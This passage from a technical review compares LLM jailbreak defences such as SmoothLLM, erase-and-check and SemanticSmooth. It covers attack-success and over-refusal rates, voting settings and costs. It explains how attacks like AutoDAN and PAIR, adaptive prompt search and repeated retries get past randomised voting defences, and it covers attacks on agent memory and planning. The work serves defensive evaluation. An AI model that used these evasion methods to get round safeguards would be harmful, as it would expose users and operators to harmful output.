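|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 34.0 | 8.0 | 94.4 | 76.0 | 13.6 |
| SmoothLLM | 8.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 90.7 | 66.6 | 59.3 |
| Erase-and-check | 0.0 | 21.1 | 46.8 | 74.0 | 56.3 | 19.2 |
| Paraphrase | 6.5 | 0.7 | 33.2 | 78.4 | 47.0 | 41.5 |
| PARDEN | 2.5 | 5.3 | 17.6 | 88.9 | 38.8 | 123.3 |
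| SafeProbing | 2.0 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 95.3 | 74.6 | 15.5 |

Erase-and-check reduced attack success to 0% on direct requests, but the undefended model answered only 2.5% of these. It also raised over-refusal from 8.0% to 46.8%, and still let through 21.1% of attacks that used the nine jailbreaks. On Qwen3.5-4B, erase-and-check raised over-refusal only from 2.4% to 2.8%.

SmoothLLM lowered the average jailbreak success rate from 34% to 20%, but its effect varied by attack. The success rate of DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested fictional scenes, fell from 42% to 6%. The success rate of CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as an encrypted coding task, fell only from 62% to 60%.

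SmoothLLM also raised the success rate of direct harmful requests, from 2.5% to 8.0% on Llama and from 3.7% to 11.5% on Qwen3.5-4B, perhaps because the typos obscured words that would have triggered a refusal. If harmful traffic resembled these test sets, SmoothLLM would reduce harmful answers overall on Llama only if jailbreaks made up more than about 28% of harmful requests.

Paraphrasing was much better than SmoothLLM at stopping jailbreaks, but it caused far more refusals and made answers less useful. SafeProbing beat SmoothLLM, doing at least as well on all nine attacks and on every measure in the table. But methods of this type commonly need access to the model's internals, so customers who use a model through a paid interface may not be able to use SafeProbing.

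Small differences between attacks mean little because each test had only 50 requests. PAIR's success rate rose from 22% to 28% with erase-and-check, even though that defence can't strengthen an attack, since it either blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged. The three extra successes must be due to chance variation in the responses or labels.

SmoothLLM was the slowest of the 16 defences on Qwen3.5-4B, taking 825 seconds per query compared with 72 without a defence. The token count rose by only 29%, which suggests that the count left out most of the responses to altered copies of the query. An operator who estimated the bill from that count would probably far underestimate it.

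Mia and colleagues also combined security, usefulness and efficiency into an overall score. The undefended model came second on Llama and third on Qwen3.5-4B, but the security part of the score used only XSTest and none of the nine jailbreaks. The scores also depend on which defences are compared, because each measure is scaled between the worst and best results. On Qwen3.5-4B, the defence RPO took 194 seconds per query but would get about 80% of the available marks for speed, because SmoothLLM was so much slower. If SmoothLLM were left out, RPO would be the slowest and get no marks for speed.

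Mia and colleagues then tested some of the defences on an agent, a model that can plan, use tools and store memories. They did not test SmoothLLM there. Erase-and-check lowered the share of harmful final responses for all three attacks:

| Attack on the agent | Harmful final responses, no defence | With erase-and-check | Unsafe step | Unsafe step, no defence | With erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
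| AgenticRed | 25.0% | 7.7% | Planning | 35.1% | 29.3% |
| MINJA | 17.3% | 5.8% | Memory | 93.2% | 91.1% |
| TRACE | 11.5% | 1.9% | Planning | 91.5% | 89.6% |

The final responses became much safer, but the agent's plans and memories hardly did. This matters because an agent may already have sent an email or changed a file by the time a defence blocks its last message. Protecting each step with a ten-copy vote would require 200 responses for a task with 20 model calls, and a mistaken refusal at any step could stop the whole task. Mia and colleagues' results for these attacks include no over-refusal rate, so it is unclear how often erase-and-check would interrupt legitimate work.

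### What N, q and γ change

The operator of a voting defence can adjust the number of copies N, the share q of the prompt that the defence changes, and the threshold γ. Suppose the judge looks for refusals, and the model refuses 60% of the altered copies of a jailbreak and 20% of the altered copies of a borderline query. The binomial formula then gives these results:

| Copies (N) | Threshold (γ) | Refusals needed to block | Jailbreak blocked | Borderline query blocked |
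|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 84% | 36% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 7 | 38% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 83% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 0.7 | 3 | 99% | 32% |

Changing γ moves the defence along a trade-off between blocking jailbreaks and answering other queries. With ten copies, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.7 makes the defence block the jailbreak more often, but it also blocks the borderline query about ten times as often. Long and colleagues would call this a safety shift.

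Adding copies can make it easier to distinguish jailbreaks from benign queries. At γ = 0.5, going from two copies to ten removes most mistaken refusals and leaves protection almost unchanged. This works because the refusal rates for jailbreaks and benign queries are on opposite sides of the threshold.

The third setting, q, changes the refusal rates themselves. Lin and colleagues found that attack success fell more when they increased q than when they increased N. Increasing q also damages benign prompts more, as the InstructionFollow results of Robey and colleagues showed, so an operator should plot both attack success and performance on benign prompts for each value of q.

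Which kind of change works better depends on the attack. With ten copies and q = 10%, changing whole words lowered PAIR's success rate to between 50% and 60%, while changing characters left it between 72% and 78%. Changing characters worked better against GCG, with success rates of 3% to 10%, compared with 17% to 26% for words. Lin and colleagues mix the two because an operator doesn't know which attack will come next.

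Neither Ji and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report results for other values of γ, although testing them would take little extra computation. An evaluator who saves the label of every response can recalculate the vote for any threshold without running the model again. The evaluator can also use these labels to compare two voting defences more fairly, by choosing thresholds at which both refuse the same share of borderline queries, say 3%, and then comparing their attack success rates.

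More copies take more time and computation. Lin and colleagues measured 0.7 seconds for a single query without the defence, 1.6 seconds for DR-Smoothing with two copies and 7.7 seconds with ten. Ten copies took 11 times as long as the baseline, although Lin and colleagues describe the overhead as insignificant.

Using more than two copies made little difference against GCG. On Llama 2 with q = 5%, the attack succeeded in at most 1.0% of cases with two copies and at most 0.8% with ten, compared with 49.4% without a defence. But Lin and colleagues don't report benign accuracy with two copies, and the tie rule makes mistaken refusals much more likely at that setting, so the attack results alone aren't enough reason to prefer two copies.

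### A million requests

Suppose a service receives 999,000 benign requests and 1,000 jailbreak attempts. A defence cuts the attack success rate from 50% to 10%, so successful jailbreaks fall by 400, from 500 to 100. It also raises over-refusal by two percentage points, which turns away 19,980 more benign requests, or about 50 for each jailbreak stopped.

These counts don't settle whether the defence is worth using, because a successful jailbreak and a mistaken refusal do different amounts of harm. The operator can put both into one sum:

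$$\text{net benefit} = J\,\Delta s\,h \;-\; B\,(\Delta r\,c_r + \Delta w\,c_w) \;-\; (J+B)\,k.$$

J is the number of jailbreak attempts, and B is the number of benign requests. Δs is the fall in attack success, and h is the average harm from a successful jailbreak. Δr is the rise in over-refusal, and c_r is the loss from one mistaken refusal. Δw is the increase in the share of benign requests that get a noticeably worse answer, and c_w is the loss from one such answer. k is the loss from the extra computation and delay for each request.

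If mistaken refusals were the defence's only drawback, it would be worthwhile when a successful jailbreak does at least 50 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. Suppose each mistaken refusal wastes 50 cents of a user's time, for a total of $9,990. If the jailbreaks only produce insults that do 10 cents of harm on average, stopping 400 of them saves $40. If one successful jailbreak in 10,000 contributes to a $10 million loss, the average harm is $1,000, and stopping 400 saves $400,000.

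As in the severity ratings for jailbreaks, h should include only what the attacker gains beyond what they could easily get elsewhere. The cost of a refusal also varies, and for someone asking about a drug overdose it may be far higher than 50 cents' worth of time.

Worse answers can matter more than refusals because they can affect many more users. If 3% of benign users get an answer that misses a requirement, another 29,970 people are affected. At DR-Smoothing's measured speeds, using ten copies would also add seven seconds per request, or about 81 days of processing time for the million requests.

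These calculations are accurate only if the benign test set matches the traffic. On Llama-3.1-8B, erase-and-check raised over-refusal by 38.8 percentage points on XSTest, which consists of borderline queries. If that increase applied to all 999,000 benign requests, there would be nearly 388,000 additional refusals. If only 1% of benign requests are borderline and the defence never blocks the others, there would be about 3,900.

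The number of attackers also matters. Suppose the 1,000 attempts come from 100 people who each try ten times, every attempt is independent, and each person needs only one success. Without the defence, 50% of attempts succeed, and nearly all 100 people succeed at least once. With it, 10% of attempts succeed, and about 65 people succeed at least once. The defence prevents 400 successful attempts but stops only about 35 people, which works out to about 570 mistaken refusals for each person stopped.

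Nobody knows h precisely, so an operator should repeat the calculation with a low and a high estimate. If the same setting is better both times, the operator doesn't need a more precise estimate. If the better setting changes, it may help to use the stricter one only where a jailbreak could do serious harm. For example, if 2% of benign requests concern computer security, a defence that raises over-refusal by two points on those requests alone would turn away about 400 benign users instead of 19,980. It would not protect against jailbreaks on other subjects, or against those that the system fails to recognise as being about computer security.

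## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Operators usually assess a defence's benefits with static attacks, in which an evaluator replays old jailbreaks. Real attackers can change their prompts until one works. To measure that risk, an evaluator needs an adaptive attack, designed against the defended system.

### Why replayed jailbreaks are a weak test

An attack on an undefended model keeps any prompt that gets a harmful answer, whether or not the prompt still works after random changes. A static test therefore contains mostly prompts that were not selected to withstand such changes.

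Suppose 100 prompts all jailbreak an undefended model. For 95 of them, the model refuses 90% of altered copies, but for the other five it refuses only 20%. If the defence takes a vote over ten altered copies, the 95 almost never work, while the other five work 97% of the time. A static test with all 100 prompts gives an attack success rate of about 5%. But an attacker who tries the prompts one by one will soon find one of the five, and can then reuse it with a 97% success rate.

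A static test is still informative if the defence fails it, because real attackers can replay old prompts too.

When attackers adapt, the defence stops fewer jailbreaks but mistakenly refuses just as many benign requests. In the earlier example of a million requests, the defence caused about 50 mistaken refusals for each jailbreak it stopped. If adapting raises the attackers' success rate from 10% to 40%, the defence stops 100 jailbreaks instead of 400 and causes about 200 mistaken refusals for each one it stops.

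### SmoothLLM and its stand-in

GCG improves a suffix by following gradients. It can't do this through SmoothLLM, which changes characters at random and then counts yes-or-no labels. Robey and colleagues therefore built a simplified version of the defence that does allow gradients, optimised suffixes against it, and then tested them on SmoothLLM with ten copies of each prompt. These suffixes were no more successful than ones optimised against an undefended model.

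The stand-in differs from SmoothLLM in several ways that could explain the failure. It changes whole tokens rather than characters, and it changes only the suffix, whereas SmoothLLM also changes the harmful request. The attack also tries to raise the average probability of a compliant opening rather than to win a vote.

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a defence works if the attack was likely to break a weak one. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a defence is weak. If the attack would have broken a weak defence 80% of the time, its failure lowers that chance to 17%. If it would have done so only 10% of the time, its failure lowers the chance only to 47%. Nobody knows how likely the stand-in attack was to break a weak defence, but the stand-in's differences from the real defence are a reason to think the probability was low.

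Testing the suffixes on the stand-in itself would help explain the result. If they succeed there but fail on SmoothLLM, the stand-in is a poor copy of the defence. If they fail on both, either the optimisation was too weak or suffixes that survive random changes are hard to find. Only the last explanation would favour the defence, and an evaluator could test it by giving the attack a larger budget.

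An attacker doesn't need gradients through the defence's vote, because PAIR and AutoDAN can run directly on a defended system. Researchers have tested later defences this way.

### SemanticSmooth under adaptive attack

Ji and colleagues ran the standard versions of PAIR and AutoDAN against each defended system, so the attacks could revise their prompts in response to the defence. The table compares the AutoDAN results with those from the static test, in percent. Each rate comes from 50 requests.

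| Defence | Vicuna, static | Vicuna, adaptive | Llama 2, static | Llama 2, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 76 | 36 |
| ICD (examples of refusals) | 48 | 86 | 8 | 34 |
| Erase-and-check | 2 | 60 | 0 | 24 |
| SmoothLLM, swap | 56 | 56 | 10 | 28 |
| SemanticSmooth, summary only | 28 | 46 | 0 | 22 |
| SemanticSmooth, learned policy | 26 | 42 | 0 | 18 |

The static and adaptive rates for the undefended models should be about the same, because without a defence there is nothing to adapt to. On undefended Llama 2, however, the rate fell from 76% to 36%, too large a drop to be chance. Something else must have changed between the two tests, so the difference between a static rate and an adaptive one may not reflect the effect of adapting. For example, PAIR's success against the learned policy on Llama 2 fell from 24% in the static test to 2% in the adaptive one. Its success on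 undefended Llama 2 also fell, from 86% to 16%, so the first drop doesn't show that adapting made the attack worse.

Comparing each defence with the undefended model in the same test is safer. Erase-and-check prevented 98% of AutoDAN's successes on Vicuna and all of them on Llama 2 in the static tests, but only a third on each model in the adaptive tests. The learned policy prevented 74% on Vicuna and 100% on Llama 2 in the static tests, but only about half on each model in the adaptive tests. ICD prevented hardly any adaptive attacks.

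A generally stronger attack also doesn't easily explain the rise in success from 2% to 60% against erase-and-check on Vicuna, because success on the undefended model fell by ten points. AutoDAN most likely found prompts that the filter didn't detect.

The adaptive test also changed which defence looked better. Erase-and-check did far better than the learned policy against static AutoDAN attacks on Vicuna, but it let through 30 adaptive ones, compared with 21 for the policy. A gap this size could just about be due to chance. Erase-and-check still did better against adaptive PAIR on all three models, for example by 28% to 34% on Vicuna.

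The learned policy hardly lowered Vicuna's accuracy on benign InstructionFollow queries, while erase-and-check roughly halved it. An operator might accept that loss to let through 2% of AutoDAN attacks instead of 26%, but probably not for the protection that remained in the adaptive test.

An attack designed specifically to defeat the vote could do better than these standard versions, so the adaptive rates are not upper limits.

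### DR-Smoothing's two-point change

Lin and colleagues used only PAIR for their adaptive test. Its success rate against DR-Smoothing with a learned policy on Vicuna was 22%, up from 20% in the static test. Their PAIR percentages are all even numbers, which suggests 50 requests per test. If so, the adaptive attack succeeded on one more request than the static one, and the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 13% to 35%.

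A small change could mean that the defence is strong or that the attack adapts poorly. The results for the other defences suggest that the attack adapts poorly. Across seven defences and four models, switching from static to adaptive PAIR had effects ranging from a two-point fall in the attack's success rate to an eight-point rise. The rate rose from 52% to 60% against SmoothLLM on Vicuna, and from 6% to 12% against erase-and-check. PAIR is designed to succeed within about twenty queries, which gives it little chance to adjust to a randomised vote.

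PAIR succeeded in 98% of cases on undefended Vicuna, so the result shows that DR-Smoothing stops most PAIR attacks even when the attacker can see its responses. The result gives little information about an attacker who searches for longer.

Lin and colleagues chose PAIR because gradients can't pass through their defence, which rules out GCG. They could also have used AutoDAN-Turbo, which needs only the model's responses. In their static test, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded against DR-Smoothing on Vicuna in 38% of cases, almost twice as often as PAIR, so an adaptive version would have been a harder test.

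Before relying on an adaptive attack, an evaluator should run it on a defence with a known weakness to check that it can adapt. A high success rate on the undefended model shows only that the attack can break that model. An evaluator can also train a separate attacking model against each defended system, as researchers did when they tested the consistency-training method OPCT.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. But none of the 12 was a voting defence, and only one, MELON, checked consistency between runs. MELON was designed to detect instructions planted in an agent's data rather than jailbreaks.

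### Trying again

Even without changing the prompt, an attacker can take advantage of a defence's randomness. SmoothLLM makes new altered copies each time, so a user who sends a blocked prompt again gets a new vote. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 tries has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. That chance reaches 50% after 69 tries and 95% after 299.

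For a vote over ten copies, p depends on α, the share of altered copies that the model refuses. The table shows the attacker's chance of getting past the vote at least once.

| α for this prompt | One try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 0.6% | 6.2% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.5% |

A test that sends each of 100 jailbreaks once can hardly distinguish α = 0.8 from α = 0.9, because it will probably record no successes or one in both cases. Yet an attacker who tries 100 times has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once when α = 0.8, and a 1.5% chance when α = 0.9. Even if none of the 100 jailbreaks in the test succeeds, the true success rate could still be 3% per try, which would give the same attacker a 95% chance.

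These calculations assume that every try has the same independent chance of success. A 1% attack success rate could instead mean that one jailbreak prompt in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, in which case resending the same prompt would not help the attacker. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by sending each prompt many times and reporting the share of prompts that succeed at least once within 1, 10 and 100 tries.

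An operator could stop simple repetition by deriving the random changes from the prompt itself, so that the same prompt always gets the same copies. An attacker who edits the prompt would still get a new vote. Limiting the number of tries would help against both, but it would also affect some benign users. If the defence wrongly refuses 2% of benign queries, a user who sends 1,000 of them will get about 20 refusals, so a rule that suspends accounts after 20 refusals would suspend many regular users.

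### Raising the attacker's cost

A defence that attackers can eventually beat may still be worth having if most of them won't make the effort. Robey and colleagues argue that SmoothLLM puts most of the computational burden on the attacker. GCG needs about 256,000 queries and 90 minutes or more to produce one suffix, whereas SmoothLLM typically uses at most 20 queries and takes about four seconds per prompt. GCG therefore uses 12,800 times as many queries as SmoothLLM does with 20 queries per prompt, and 128,000 times as many as it does with two. That is a difference of four to five orders of magnitude, not the five to six they report.

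This comparison doesn't show that SmoothLLM makes the attacker do more work, because GCG needs the same 256,000 queries when there is no defence. It also compares computation that the attacker does once per suffix with computation that the operator does on every request. With ten copies, the operator generates nine extra responses per request, so after about 28,000 requests, most of them probably benign, the extra responses outnumber the attacker's queries. Each GCG query also takes less computation than a full response, since it only scores a short opening.

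Robey and colleagues also measured how attack success changed with the attacker's effort. They saved GCG's suffixes after every 50 of its 500 steps and replayed them against SmoothLLM with different numbers of copies. More steps tended to raise the success rate, and more copies lowered it. But they had optimised the suffixes against the undefended model, so the results don't show how much effort it would take to beat SmoothLLM.

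To show that a defence makes jailbreaks harder, an evaluator would have to run an adaptive attack with and without it and record how many tries and how much time, money and skill the first success takes. The average number of tries can mislead on its own. If the chance of success per try falls from 50% to 1%, the average rises from two tries to 100, but at SmoothLLM's speed on Vicuna, 100 tries take about seven minutes.

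The evaluator should also check whether a successful prompt works for other users and other harmful requests. If it does, one skilled attacker can publish it, and people without that skill can use it.

Nasr and colleagues accept computational difficulty as a protection only if an attacker can't overcome it with a few days of GPU time. This standard is sensible where one successful attack would be disastrous, but too strict for a service whose main problem is casual users who give up after a few refusals. There, the value of the defence depends on how many people give up and whether the harm they would have done outweighs the worse answers everyone else gets.

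### What old results say about current models

Most of the adaptive evidence on voting defences comes from Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, all released by 2023. The newest model in DR-Smoothing's tests was Qwen2.5-7B, from 2024. Even among older models, the effect of a voting defence varied greatly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives static results for the random-search attack:

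| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 89% | 68% |
| Llama 2 | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 56% |

Without a defence, the attack was about equally successful on the first three models. SmoothLLM stopped it completely on Llama 2 but prevented only about a quarter of its successes on Vicuna and GPT-4. The attack's handwritten template may have been enough to jailbreak some models by itself, so disrupting the optimised part made little difference. Someone who had tested only Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 would have badly overestimated the protection for GPT-4.

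Newer models could change the results in either direction. A model that interprets misspelled text more accurately may give better answers to altered benign queries, but it may also recover more of the meaning of an altered jailbreak. A model that detects harmful intent more reliably will refuse more altered copies, which makes the vote more effective. It will also refuse more of the original jailbreaks, so fewer will remain for the vote to block.

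More recent tests on open models give some reason for concern. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defences, including SmoothLLM, SemanticSmooth and erase-and-check, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They used 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources. All were fluent text with no separate part that a defence could remove to make them harmless. The attacks were static, so a defence that fails against them has failed an easier test than an adaptive attack.

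Randomly changing characters raised attack success in these tests, as it did for plain harmful requests in Mia and colleagues' tests. Pratap and colleagues found that attack success against erase-and-check stayed the same however many tokens the defence deleted. Deleting text from the end can't expose a plain harmful request if the whole prompt carries the harmful meaning.

Pratap and colleagues also found that, for a given kind of attack, the choice of model affected safety more than the choice of defence. If so, an operator might gain more by switching to a model that refuses more jailbreaks than by adding a vote, as long as the new model answers benign queries at least as well.

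These two studies tested open models of at most 35 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the largest closed models. A static test on those models may also need to be very large. If known attacks succeed 2% of the time without a vote and 1% with one, an evaluator needs about 2,300 attack prompts for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A more efficient approach is to start with jailbreaks that work on the model, alter each one many times, and measure how often the model refuses the altered copies. If it refuses most copies of most of these jailbreaks, a vote could help, and an adaptive test is the next step. If it answers most copies, adding more of them to the vote will weaken the defence. Testers should also apply the same alterations to benign queries on the same model, because the damage they do to answers may have changed too.
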